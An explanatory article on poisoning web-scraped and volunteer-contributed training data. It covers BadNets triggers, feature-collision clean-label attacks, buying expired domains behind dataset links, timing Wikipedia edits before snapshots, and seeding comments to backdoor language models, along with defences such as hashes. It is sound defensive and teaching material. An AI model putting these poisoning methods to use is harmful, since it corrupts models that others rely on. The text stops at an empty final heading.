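# Poisoning of web-scraped and volunteer-contributed training data, and why human review misses it

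## What data poisoning is and how public datasets are built

Data poisoning means altering training data so that a model trained on it behaves as an attacker wants. The attacker doesn't need to tamper with the finished model. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when the target was software that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed two years later, and most research since then has dealt with image classifiers.

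Public datasets are exposed to poisoning because strangers supply their contents. Anyone can edit an encyclopedia article, upload a voice recording, or host a picture that a web crawler will collect. Much of this material, though not all, is used to train models without human review.

### How examples shape a classifier

An image classifier is a function with a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. The pixel values of an image go in and a probability for each class comes out; the class with the highest probability is the answer. To find good parameters, a developer needs a training set of labelled images and a loss function, which measures how far the model's answers lie from the labels. In the notation that Turner, Tsipras and Mądry use in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019), slightly simplified, training tries to

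minimise over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ L(xᵢ, yᵢ, θ)

where xᵢ is an image, yᵢ its label, θ the parameters, L the loss and n the number of examples. Labels appear in the formula and truth does not. A photograph of a frog with the label "bird" enters the sum on the same terms as an honest photograph of a bird. It can even count for more, because the usual procedure adjusts the parameters in small steps, on a random handful of examples at a time, and the examples that the model currently gets wrong cause the larger adjustments.

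A neural network does this work in layers. The early layers turn the image into a list of numbers, and the last layer picks a class from that list. The space of all such lists is the feature space. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) define it as the activations of the layer just before the classification step. In the two networks they attacked, the list had 193 and 2,048 entries. Two frog photographs with almost no pixels in common can be close together in feature space, and the last layer separates the frog cluster from the bird cluster with a flat boundary.

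This picture explains why a few altered examples can change a model's later behaviour. Suppose a new training image lands on the frog side of the boundary but is labelled "bird". Training tends to shift the boundary until the image falls on the bird side. The model then also classifies as birds any frogs that lie between the old and new boundaries, although nobody altered those images. When training also adjusts the earlier layers, the feature space can move too. This complicates the geometry, but the model depends on its examples just as much.

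Developers often download a network that someone else has trained, keep its feature space and fit only a new last layer, which is called fine-tuning. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, treats fine-tuning and training from scratch as separate settings with a shared weakness. In both, the developer controls the training but takes the data from outside, because collecting and labelling it in-house costs too much.

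### What attackers want and what they alter

The crudest aim is to lower the model's overall accuracy. One early attack on spam filters used spam filled with words from legitimate mail, so that the retrained filter began to block legitimate mail too. NIST points out that ordinary accuracy measurements usually reveal such attacks. Turner and colleagues add that they tend to work only on simple models. A large network can memorise the bad examples and still do well on clean data.

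Targeted poisoning is much harder to notice because the attacker wants the model to misclassify one chosen, unmodified input and otherwise behave normally. Shafahi and colleagues give the example of a retailer who wants a spam filter to catch a competitor's email. The retailer cannot edit the competitor's message, but can send mail to the people whose inboxes supply the filter's training data.

In a backdoor attack, a model learns from poisoned data a behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. Without the trigger the model works as its owner expects, so testing it on clean images does not reveal the backdoor. This gives the attacker flexibility, but the attacker must both poison the training data and later add the trigger to an input.

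For any of these aims, the attacker can alter the labels, the inputs or both. Altering only the labels, so that a genuine picture has a false description, is called label flipping. Cinà and colleagues report a case in which extremists submitted pictures of portable ovens on wheels tagged "Jewish baby strollers" to corrupt Google's image search. Any poisoning that uses wrong labels is called dirty-label poisoning, whether or not the attacker also alters the inputs. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters only the inputs, and every altered sample still has the label a careful human would give it.

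The stroller images show that people do attempt this kind of manipulation, though the target was a search engine. When Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) wrote *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, they knew of no real attack that had worked by poisoning a web-scale training set. Nearly everything known about such attacks comes from researchers who poisoned their own models.

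### BadNets: a patch and a false label

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) described the first published backdoor in *BadNets*, and it is also the simplest to understand. They copied some of the training images from a standard collection of handwritten digits, added a trigger (a single bright pixel or a small bright pattern) to the bottom right corner of each copy, gave the copies a false label and retrained the network on the enlarged set. They tested the single-pixel trigger on all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. On digits with the trigger, the error measured against the false label never exceeded 0.09%, so the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the poisoned model gives the attacker's chosen answer, was above 99.9%.

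Gu and colleagues then used a set of 8,612 pictures of US traffic signs. The trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note near the bottom of the sign, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, and stop signs with the sticker were falsely labeled as speed-limit signs. Depending on the sticker, the network misread between 90% and 94% of the stop signs that carried it. The network also classified a real stop sign near the researchers' office, with a yellow Post-it on it, as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Average accuracy on clean signs stayed within three percentage points of the 90% achieved by a network trained without poisoned data, which Gu and colleagues consider enough to pass validation. But for the network trained with the bomb sticker, accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs fell from 88% to 76%, so a tester who checked each class separately might have noticed a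 problem.

The digit attack still worked when poisoned images made up 10% of the training set, a large share by later standards. The BadNets attacker also had more power than a contributor to a public dataset. Gu and colleagues imagined a customer who pays a dishonest outside firm to train a model. The firm could change the training settings as well as the data, and in some of the digit attacks it had to change both. In the same year, other researchers adapted the method to attackers who only contribute samples.

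A reviewer can spot this poison at a glance because the label doesn't match the image. For example, a picture of a stop sign is labeled "speed limit". The poisoned images that Turner and colleagues reproduced also have an unnatural black-and-white pattern in the corner. To test a modest review effort, they trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images, then used it to sort a training set of 50,000 images, 100 of them poisoned, by how badly each label fitted the classifier's prediction. The 300 worst-fitting images included about 20 of the poisoned ones, while a random draw of 300 would contain fewer than one on average. About 80 poisoned images remained outside that group, but a reviewer who finds 20 images labeled "bird" that plainly show something else has good reason to keep looking.

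The attack depends on the same false label that exposes it. If the picture and label agree, the model can learn the class from the picture and is unlikely to learn the trigger. Clean-label methods are meant to make the attack work without false labels.

### Who checks a public dataset, and when

ImageNet, for years the standard benchmark in object recognition, received far more human attention than most datasets. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, count 14.2 million images in the whole collection and about 1.2 million in the 1,000-class training set for its yearly competition. The builders began with WordNet, a database of English words grouped by meaning. They sent each class's synonyms to several image search engines, then added related terms ("whippet dog" besides "whippet") and translations into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and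 Italian. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) stresses that the search query fixed each image's label before any person had seen the picture.

Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then looked at grids of candidate images beside a definition of the class and marked the ones that contained the object. Several workers judged each image, and it was added only if a convincing majority had marked it. At least ten people voted on a first sample of images from each class, and an algorithm used their level of agreement to set how many votes the remaining images in that class needed. Images of a Burmese cat, for example, needed more votes than images of a cat. Independent checkers later examined 80 classes and found 99.7% of the images correct, and a later check of 1,500 competition images found five errors.

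That is an impressive figure for honest mistakes, but the workers judged only what each picture showed, once, before release. If someone altered a picture of a Burmese cat and it still showed a Burmese cat, they would correctly approve it.

Caption datasets don't rely on voters. *LAION-400M* (Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues, 2021) describes how a community project assembled about 400 million image-text pairs. The software searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for every image with alt text, the description a web page supplies for use when an image cannot load. It downloaded the images and dropped duplicates and any pair with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image. The main filter then used CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns images and texts into lists of numbers that a program can compare. The software discarded every pair with a similarity below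 0.3, on a scale where 1 means that the two lists point in the same direction. People chose the 0.3 threshold by looking at examples, but nobody checked the pairs one by one, which Carlini and colleagues consider infeasible at this scale.

The successor, *LAION-5B* (2022), follows the same method with cut-offs of 0.28 for English and 0.26 for other languages. According to *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), about 50 billion pairs were available before the CLIP filter, and 5.85 billion remained after it. The filter removes most pairs, but it checks only whether the picture matches the caption, so a poisoned picture that suits its caption has a good chance of passing. The LAION datasets are still widely used, and the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) names them as the most common open data source for people who want to reproduce or extend CLIP.

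LAION-400M was released as a list of links with captions and similarity scores, and users download the images themselves. One machine can download 100 million of them in 20 hours. LAION's software computed each score from the image at the link on the day of collection, but users train on whatever the link returns when they download it, which may be months or years later. By then, the domain may have expired and been bought by someone else.

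Contributors to volunteer collections check each other's work, sometimes only after it is published. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, for example, and other editors undo vandalism within a few minutes on average. But models are trained on periodic snapshots of the site, so a bad edit made just before a snapshot remains in that snapshot even if an editor later undoes it on the site.

Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of donated speech, has volunteers check recordings before release. One volunteer reads a sentence aloud, and others listen and vote on whether the recording matches the text. According to Ardila, Branson and colleagues (2019), in *Common Voice*, two votes in favour make a clip valid and two against make it invalid, so no clip needs more than three listeners. Only valid clips enter the official training sets. Sentences that volunteers submit need approval from two of three reviewers.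 By 2025 the collection had reached 33,815 hours in 137 languages, according to *Quechua Speech Datasets in Common Voice* (2025), which also notes that anyone may validate recordings as well as contribute them.

iNaturalist, a site where people post photographs of plants and animals, relies on agreement about the species. Once the community reaches a consensus, *The iNaturalist Species Classification and Detection Dataset* (2017) explains, the observation receives a "research-grade" label, and researchers build training sets from archives of such observations. *Benchmarking Representation Learning for Natural World Image Collections* (2021), which introduced one of these sets, took the community's labels as correct without checking them again, although a small informal comparison had found that they matched an expert's only about 85% of the time.

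### The outside attacker

The attacker who matters for public data is an outsider who controls a few samples but not the labelling, the training code or the model. This attacker can't directly control a Mechanical Turk vote, a caption already fixed in LAION's index or a consensus of naturalists. Someone who puts up a web page before it is crawled does control both the picture and its alt text, and some research assumes this kind of attacker. Carlini and colleagues assume a weaker one, who can change what a few web addresses return but not the captions or the list of addresses. NIST calls control over examples without control over labels a realistic assumption, and mentions malware detection, where attackers can submit files to the shared databases but antivirus products assign the labels.

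Poisoning studies also make assumptions about what the attacker knows, separate from what the attacker controls. Shafahi and colleagues assume the attacker knows the victim's model and its parameters. Turner and colleagues, in their main experiments, assume the attacker knows the architecture and training procedure. Both justify this by arguing that developers reuse the same few standard networks. That argument is reasonable when a developer fine-tunes a famous public model, but weaker when a company trains its own network in private.

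The poison rate is the share of the training set that the attacker controls, and even a low rate can mean many samples in a large dataset. At the 10% rate in BadNets, an attacker on LAION-400M would need 40 million images, which an outsider could not realistically supply. At 0.01%, the attacker would need 40,000. A reviewer who checked 1,000 random images from a dataset poisoned at that lower rate would have slightly less than a one in ten chance of seeing a poisoned one.

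## How outsiders get samples into public datasets

In 2023 an outsider could have taken control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 images, for $60 a year. Carlini and colleagues calculated this price by finding which of the dataset's links pointed to expired domains that were for sale. They call the method split-view poisoning, because people who download the dataset later get different images from the same address than its builders did. Outsiders can also edit Wikipedia, post comments or upload files, and the routes differ in how much of each sample the attacker controls.

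### Buying the domain behind an old link

Split-view poisoning works on datasets that consist of links and captions, such as LAION-400M. The maintainers leave out the images because storage is expensive and copyright or privacy rules may forbid copying. In the months after publication, some website owners stop paying for their domain names, and anyone can then buy the lapsed names. The buyer controls what every address on the domain returns, including the addresses listed in the dataset. People who download the dataset after the purchase receive the buyer's images and store them under the old captions. The buyer doesn't need to know when people will download the dataset, but must keep paying for the domain until they do.

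Carlini and colleagues looked for expired domains that were for sale in three datasets of faces, mostly of celebrities, and seven of captioned web images. They counted a domain as expired if four lookups, from two data centres in May and August 2022, found no record of it, and as buyable if a registrar also had it for sale. They left out domains owned by squatters, who tend to ask high prices. They then ranked the buyable domains by images per dollar and calculated how many images someone could control by spending $1,000.

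| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% |
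| CC3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% |

The 2024 revision of the paper by Carlini and colleagues gives two ranges for the share of the data an attacker could poison with $1,000. The text gives 0.02% to 0.79%, while the table, reproduced in part above, gives 0.01% to 0.61%. The range in the text matches the one an earlier version gave for $10,000, so it is probably left over from that version and the table is the better guide. The difference matters little to an attacker, since earlier poisoning experiments on this kind of model often needed only 0.01% of the data.

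Older datasets are more exposed because more of their domains have had time to lapse, but new datasets are exposed too. Carlini and colleagues checked COYO-700M on the day it was released and found that 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that could be bought for less than $1,000 in total. The maintainers had spent nearly a year collecting the links, and some of the websites had disappeared before the list was published.

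The attack only affects people who download the images after the domain changes hands. To find out whether people were still downloading them, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains for each dataset, the three that hosted the most images and three chosen at random, and logged the requests. According to Carlini in *Practical poisoning of machine learning models*, the purchases gave them control of 0.01% of each dataset. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the addresses they held from that dataset and at least half its requests were for those addresses. Even by this strict count, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months. CC3M, a set of captioned web images from 2018, still had at least 29 downloads a month. Their server returned a "not found" error for every request, so nobody received a poisoned image.

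### Choosing captions instead of writing them

Earlier attacks on models like CLIP had assumed that the attacker controlled both images and captions. Someone who buys a domain can change the images but not the captions, so Carlini and colleagues looked for existing captions that suited the attack. To make a model classify an unrelated picture as an apple, they searched LAION-400M for captions that contained the word "apple" and belonged to images on domains they could buy. They picked 1,000 of these captions and replaced each one's image with that picture, so the model would be trained on 1,000 copies of it with captions about apples.

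They did this for ten pictures, each with a different wrong class. They also placed ten harmless pictures under captions that LAION's own metadata marked as unsafe, so that the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion would treat them as pornography or similar material. The domains for each of the two attacks would have cost $1,000 at most. The researchers made all the replacements in their own copy of the dataset and trained one model on it. The misclassification attack worked for six of the ten pictures, and the attack on the safety filter worked for nine of ten. These success rates are rough because each attack had only ten targets and there was a single training run. The 1,000 images for each target made up only 0.00025% of the dataset.

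LAION's CLIP filter would probably have rejected an unrelated picture under a caption about apples, but the attacker swaps the picture after the filtering. A user who recalculated the similarity scores after downloading could discard many of the mismatched pairs, and a person who looked at one would see the problem immediately. To pass both checks, the attacker needs a replacement picture that still fits the old caption.

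### What a hash can guarantee

Maintainers can block split-view poisoning with cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file, and changing even one pixel of an image produces a different string. The maintainers calculate a hash for each image when they collect it and publish the hash next to the link. Download software then calculates the hash of whatever the server returns and discards the file if its hash doesn't match the published one. With a secure method such as SHA-256, a new domain owner can't practically make a different image with the same hash.

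Carlini and colleagues recommended this to the maintainers of all ten datasets, and by the time of their 2024 revision six of the datasets came with SHA-256 hashes: LAION-400M, the three parts of LAION-5B in the table, CC3M and Conceptual 12M. PubFig and FaceScrub already had hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each checked them. Carlini and colleagues also added a hash check to img2dataset, the program behind about three quarters of the requests to their domains. Users have to turn the check on, though, and the paper doesn't report how many do.

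Users have a good reason to leave hash checking off, because websites routinely resize, crop and compress their images, and each of these harmless changes also changes the file's hash. Of the 3.3 million images in CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the files that Carlini and colleagues had from 2018. A user who insisted on matching hashes would therefore keep about a third of the original dataset. According to Carlini and colleagues, LAION made its hashes optional because many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one.

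COYO-700M includes a perceptual hash, which gives similar values to pictures that look alike. Checking images against it would keep many of the harmlessly altered ones, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to have the same perceptual hash as the original. Carlini and colleagues therefore don't consider it a real defence.

When Carlini and colleagues submitted their paper to a security conference, the reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing, so it doesn't expose a flaw in any established defence. They agreed, but replied that this protection was missing from every large dataset of the previous decade. Three more datasets, MMC4, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC, were released after the first version of the paper and also had no hashes. The reply is convincing, because integrity checks can't protect datasets that don't use them.

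In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in other countries issued non-binding joint guidance on data security for AI. The version published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) advises organisations to make sure that nobody has tampered with their data at any point in a system's life. According to BABL AI's *NSA, CISA, and Allies Release Joint Guidance on Securing Data for AI*, the guidance recommends hash checks, regular re-crawling by dataset maintainers, and formal certification by data and model providers. Re-crawling would let maintainers remove links that no longer lead to the original image.

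Even if everyone checks the hash, a match shows only that the file is the one the maintainers hashed, not that it was clean when they collected it. If an attacker's image was already poisoned when the crawler collected it, the poisoned file will match the hash.

Hashes that maintainers add long after collection have the same weakness, because they match whatever the server returned on the day of the later download, including any image an attacker had swapped in by then. For LAION-400M, Carlini and colleagues had the original CLIP representations but not the original image files. When they compared these representations with images they downloaded in April 2022, about five months after the release, they found that 175 million images had changed measurably.

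### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

An attacker can poison the Wikipedia snapshots that developers train on, even though buying a domain wouldn't give them control of the site. In frontrunning poisoning, the attacker edits an article shortly before the snapshot software copies it, so the edit stays in the snapshot even if someone later reverts it on Wikipedia.

The English Wikipedia produces snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs run in parallel, each copying its own block of articles in order of their ID numbers, and the whole job takes nearly a day. The attacker therefore has to predict when the software will reach a particular article. Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, publishes the start time, and the copying speed barely changes from one snapshot to the next. Carlini and colleagues use the previous snapshot as a timetable:

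t ≈ t₀ + (t′ − t₀′)

Here t is when the software will copy the article, t₀ is when the current snapshot started, and t′ and t₀′ are the corresponding times for the previous snapshot. If the software reached an article six hours into the previous snapshot, it will probably reach it about six hours into the current one.

Wikipedia doesn't publish the time at which its software copies each article into a snapshot, but it publishes the time of every edit. The software must have copied the article after the last edit that appears in the snapshot and before the first edit that doesn't. For an article that people rarely edit, those two edits may be days apart. However, the software copied the neighbouring articles shortly before and after, so their edits narrow the interval. Carlini and colleagues estimated the copying time to within 27 minutes on average. Predicting the time for the next snapshot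 usually added an error of no more than half an hour, so an attacker could typically time an edit to within an hour.

They then needed to know how long bad edits survive. From the records of all edits between January 2021 and June 2022, they estimated that about 32% of reverted edits had stayed up for more than an hour. An edit can fail in two ways: it comes after the software has copied the article, or it comes so early that someone reverts it first. For each article, they multiplied

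(1 if the edit comes before the copy, otherwise 0) × (the probability that nobody has reverted it by the time of the copy)

and took the average over all articles. They were deliberately pessimistic about the uncertain copying time, using the earliest possible moment in the first factor and the latest in the second. With the best choice of how early to edit, the average was 6.5%.

Carlini and colleagues estimate that if someone made one well-timed edit to every English Wikipedia article, at least 6.5% of the edits would end up in the snapshot. Nobody could do this in practice, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks vandals. The researchers also chose the best timing with hindsight. But an attacker interested in a few particular articles could try several times on each, which the estimate doesn't account for. The researchers made no edits because they considered it unethical,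 so the estimate has never been tested on the live site.

Wikipedias in other languages are often easier targets than the English one. Carlini and colleagues repeated the calculation for 35 of them and found that 22 were more exposed. Between 0.95% and 25.3% of edits would end up in a snapshot, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy and change less between snapshots, which makes the timing more predictable. Training sets in these languages also tend to depend more on Wikipedia.

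Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order, making it harder to predict when each one will be copied. An attacker would then have to keep a bad edit in place until the copying finished. Carlini and colleagues found that bad edits last an average of 2.5 hours before being reverted. This is much longer than the few minutes usually quoted for vandalism, apparently because a minority of edits survive for a very long time. If the copying took 24 hours, a random order would protect about 1 − 2.5/24, or 90%, of articles. Attackers with many accounts could weaken this protection by repeating the edit after each revert.

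Wikipedia could protect articles more thoroughly by holding back each snapshot and applying any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Editors revert about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so a one-day delay would leave about a tenth of them in the snapshot. Neither method helps much if the edit looks harmless or if few people watch the article. Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness when Carlini and colleagues reported it, but the paper doesn't mention any change to the snapshots.

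### Posting comments on other people's pages

The effect of a poisoned Wikipedia article depends on the training set. Wikipedia supplied more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, Google's 2018 language model. But Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that it makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open corpus for language models. Nearly all the rest comes from Common Crawl, where Carlini and colleagues' defences don't apply because nobody has a trusted original copy of the whole web to compare with, and no editor is responsible for it. An attacker can set up a website and wait for the crawler, but Graf and colleagues studied how to get text onto other people's websites.

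Their attacker runs software that posts comments on a large number of pages, much as propaganda bots do on social media. Most of those comments will never reach a training set. HalfLife, the method that Graf and colleagues developed to estimate how many will, multiplies three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

Each probability assumes that the comment has passed the previous stage. For the first, they scanned 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl release of late 2025 and found comments on 3.4%. For the second, they took saved copies of such pages and replaced real comments with poisoned questions and answers, about 38 words each. The program that Dolma 3 uses to extract text from web pages kept 71.9% of them. For the third, they ran the extracted pages through Dolma 3's filters. Of these pages, 28.8% passed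 a set of simple rules about things like length and repetition, 40.4% of the remainder passed the filter for English, and 47.1% of what was left passed an automatic judgement of quality. Together that makes 5.5%. The result is

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

About 13 of every 10,000 pages an attacker tries would end up in the training set with the poison intact, a rate of 0.13% (the paper's introduction gives 0.15%). Graf and colleagues set a target of 250 documents, which Souly and colleagues (2025) had found to be enough to plant a backdoor in a language model. Reaching that target would take roughly 190,000 attempts.

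Most of those attempts reach pages with no comment section. An attacker who already had a list of pages with comments would need to post only 250 / (0.719 × 0.055) ≈ 6,300 times, which isn't many for an automated program.

On the other hand, 3.4% may be too high. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, Graf and colleagues found that only 84,429, or 23%, let people post without an account. If the attacker can only use those, the overall probability falls to about 0.03%, and reaching the target takes about 820,000 attempts. The estimate also doesn't account for moderators and spam filters that remove comments, or for the chance that the crawler returns to the page after the comment appears. Graf and colleagues tested the posting software only on their own installations of WordPress, a common website program, with settings that allowed anonymous comments. They didn't post anything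 on live websites.

The wording of a comment has little effect on whether it survives filtering. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 revise comments over several rounds, telling it each time which ones had survived, and the survival rate didn't improve significantly. This is to be expected when filters evaluate the whole page, since a comment is only a small part of it.

Wording matters much more if the developer has a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training, as some now do. When Graf and colleagues tried this, claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3% of documents, while strings of random characters survived in 1.2%. In comments meant to make a model give harmful answers after a trigger, the trigger survived in 6.7%. Rewriting therefore removes most of the text a backdoor needs but leaves many ordinary false claims in place.

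#### What the comments did to models

Graf and colleagues also trained language models from scratch on Dolma 3 web text with added poison. The poison was short exchanges that praised one company over a rival (Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, Pfizer over Moderna). They gave each model 20 new questions per pair and compared the probabilities it assigned to two answers that were identical except for the company names. A model with no preference would favour the attacker's company about 50% of the time. Their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, favoured it 52.5% of the time without poison, 63.7% when poison made up 0.001% of the training text, and about 71% at both 0.01% and 0.1%.

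Developers normally fine-tune a language model on examples of good conversations before they release it. When Graf and colleagues did this with no poisoned examples, most of the effect disappeared. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the shift fell from 18.6 percentage points to 7.4 in their smallest model, which has 65 million parameters, and from 19.0 to 2.6 in their largest. The poisoned exchanges carried "User" and "Assistant" labels, which a filter could easily find. Without the labels, the largest model showed no shift after fine-tuning.

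All these models are tiny by current standards. If fine-tuning keeps getting better at removing the effect as models grow, comments like these would hardly change the preferences of a commercial chatbot. The experiment doesn't show what would happen to a backdoor, which stays inactive during ordinary conversations.

The 190,000 attempts would also supply far less poison than this experiment used. For the largest model, 0.001% of the training text is about 520,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), or very roughly 10,000 comments. At HalfLife's rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try almost 8 million pages to get that many into the training set. So the case for a small-scale attack through comments depends on the 250-document result for backdoors, because matching the amount of poison in this experiment would take a much larger campaign.

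#### Why adverts fail

Graf and colleagues found that attackers can't get text into Common Crawl by buying online adverts, even though they can pay to have it appear on thousands of websites whose owners never look at it. The page that a web server sends out contains only an empty slot, which the visitor's browser fills by running a script that holds an auction among advertisers. Common Crawl saves the page without running scripts, so the slot stays empty. Graf and colleagues found no text adverts among more than a million advert slots in its data.

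They then loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, as some other crawlers do. About three quarters of the slots displayed the advert in a sealed frame whose text isn't accessible from the surrounding page. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but it was either Google's own filler links or stray program code. These results cover only adverts that networks place automatically, not sponsored articles, which publishers put into the page itself.

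#### How developers and websites could respond

Developers could remove comment sections before extracting a page's text, though this would also remove honest discussion. They could also give less weight to pages where anyone can post, or compare copies of a page from different crawls and treat newly added comments with suspicion. Graf and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that current curation pipelines mostly judge whole documents and don't separate comments from the main text.

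Website owners can make it harder to poison datasets through comments by requiring accounts and limiting how often people post. WordPress runs about 85% of the pages with comments, so better protection in WordPress would prevent much of this poisoning.

### Uploading samples directly

Volunteer projects ask strangers for files, so an attacker only has to submit one that passes the project's checks, without needing a lapsed domain or a well-timed edit. On Common Voice, someone with three accounts could upload a clip from one and use the other two to cast the two votes it needs, unless Mozilla noticed that the same person controlled all three.

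On iNaturalist, the attacker wouldn't need extra accounts. They could upload a photograph of a real finch with small changes to the pixels. Honest naturalists would identify the finch correctly, and their agreement would give the poisoned image a trustworthy label. Both scenarios follow from the projects' rules but don't describe known attacks.

Some websites let users upload complete datasets, so the uploader controls the images, the labels and the description. An attacker could copy a well-known dataset, alter a few hundred samples and upload the result under a similar name. A hash on the download page wouldn't reveal the changes, because the attacker would have calculated it from the altered files. Users would have to compare the files with hashes that the original maintainers published somewhere else.

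Carlini and colleagues' defences assume that the maintainers are honest and that nobody has broken into their systems. In case either assumption is wrong, they propose a public record of every dataset's links, captions and hashes, similar to the public logs of website security certificates. Such a record would expose a maintainer or intruder who gave different versions to different users, but not poison that everybody receives.

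### The search for real cases

Carlini and colleagues looked for evidence of past split-view poisoning by searching for domains that had changed owners since a dataset's release and now returned different images. In CC3M, for which they had the original files, they checked every domain with more than ten images. Only one fitted the pattern, and it belonged to a squatter whose server returned an advert for every image request. Two other domains looked suspicious at first, but their owners had let the registration lapse temporarily.

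LAION-400M was harder to check because 183 million of its images, spread over 4.2 million domains, had changed by August 2022. Carlini and colleagues looked at a few thousand of these domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and found nothing malicious. That is reassuring about the domains with the most changes, but an attack on a few thousand images could easily be in the domains they didn't examine.

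In experiments described as "poisoning ImageNet", researchers download the dataset, alter some of the images on their own computers and train a model on the altered copy. The results show what would happen if the dataset contained poison. They aren't evidence that anyone has tampered with the files ImageNet's maintainers distribute.

The closest thing to a real case seems to be an accident. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025), researchers trained a CLIP model on CC3M and ranked the images by their isolation in the model's feature space. When they inspected the most isolated images, they found some were notices reading "this image is no longer available", which websites had returned in place of the original pictures. The dataset still paired these notices with the old captions, as happens in split-view poisoning, but no attacker was involved.

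The researchers also found 798 nearly identical pictures of a birthday cake, about 0.03% of the dataset, all with the same caption about candles in the shape of numbers. They suspected that models had learned the picture as a trigger, so they used a method for reconstructing triggers on their own model and on a publicly released one that other people had trained on Conceptual 12M. They recovered a trigger pattern from both. Nobody appears to have planned this, but an attacker who wanted the same result could publish several hundred copies of a picture with the same alt text and wait for a crawler to collect them.

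## Correctly labelled poison aimed at one test image

An attacker who controls pictures but not their labels can still make a model misclassify one chosen photograph. Shafahi and colleagues showed this in 2018 with a method they call feature collision. The attacker chooses a target, the test image the model should get wrong, and a base, an ordinary picture from the class the model should mistake it for. To make a model classify an aeroplane as a frog, for example, the attacker starts with a picture of a frog. The attacker alters its pixels until the network computes nearly the same features for it as for the aeroplane, while a person still sees a frog. A reviewer then correctly labels the altered picture "frog". A model trained on it learns to associate those features with frogs, so it can misclassify the aeroplane as one.

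### How feature collision works

The attacker looks for the image x that minimises

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here f gives the features of an image, x is the altered picture, t is the target image and b is the base image, the original frog. The first term, ‖f(x) − f(t)‖², is the squared distance between x and the target in feature space, and making it small places the altered frog among the aeroplanes in that space. The second term, ‖x − b‖², is the squared distance between the pixels of x and those of the original frog. Without this second term, the best solution would be a copy of the aeroplane, which a reviewer would label "aeroplane". The number β sets the balance between the two terms. A large β keeps the picture close to the original but leaves its features further from the target's, while a small β allows visible damage.

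The attacker's software works in rounds. In each one, it changes the pixels slightly to bring the image's features closer to the target's, then moves every pixel part of the way back towards the base image. Shafahi and colleagues ran up to 1,000 rounds for large photographs and 12,000 for tiny ones. The method works because small changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in a network's features.

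### A worked example

Suppose a network describes every picture with two numbers. The training set contains two frogs, at (0, 0) and (0, 2), and two aeroplanes, at (10, 0) and (10, 2). The network's last layer separates the classes with the straight line that leaves the widest gap between them. That line is vertical and crosses the horizontal axis at 5. The target is an aeroplane at (7, 1), which is on the aeroplane side, so the model classifies it correctly.

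The attacker uses another frog picture, with features (0, 1), as the base. Its squared distance from the target is 7² = 49. Altering the picture moves its features to (6.8, 1) and reduces the squared distance to 0.2² = 0.04. If the squared pixel changes add up to 2 and β is 0.25, the whole expression falls from 49 to 0.04 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.54.

The picture enters the training set with the label "frog". The last layer now has to separate a frog at 6.8 from the aeroplanes at 10, so the line moves to the middle of that gap, at 8.4. The target, still at 7, is now on the frog side.

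The attack would have failed if the training set had contained an unpoisoned aeroplane image close to the target. With one at (7.1, 1), the line would have moved only to 6.95, and the model would still have classified the target correctly. Targets that are unusual for their class should therefore be easier to attack, because they have few similar training images.

### Retraining only the last layer

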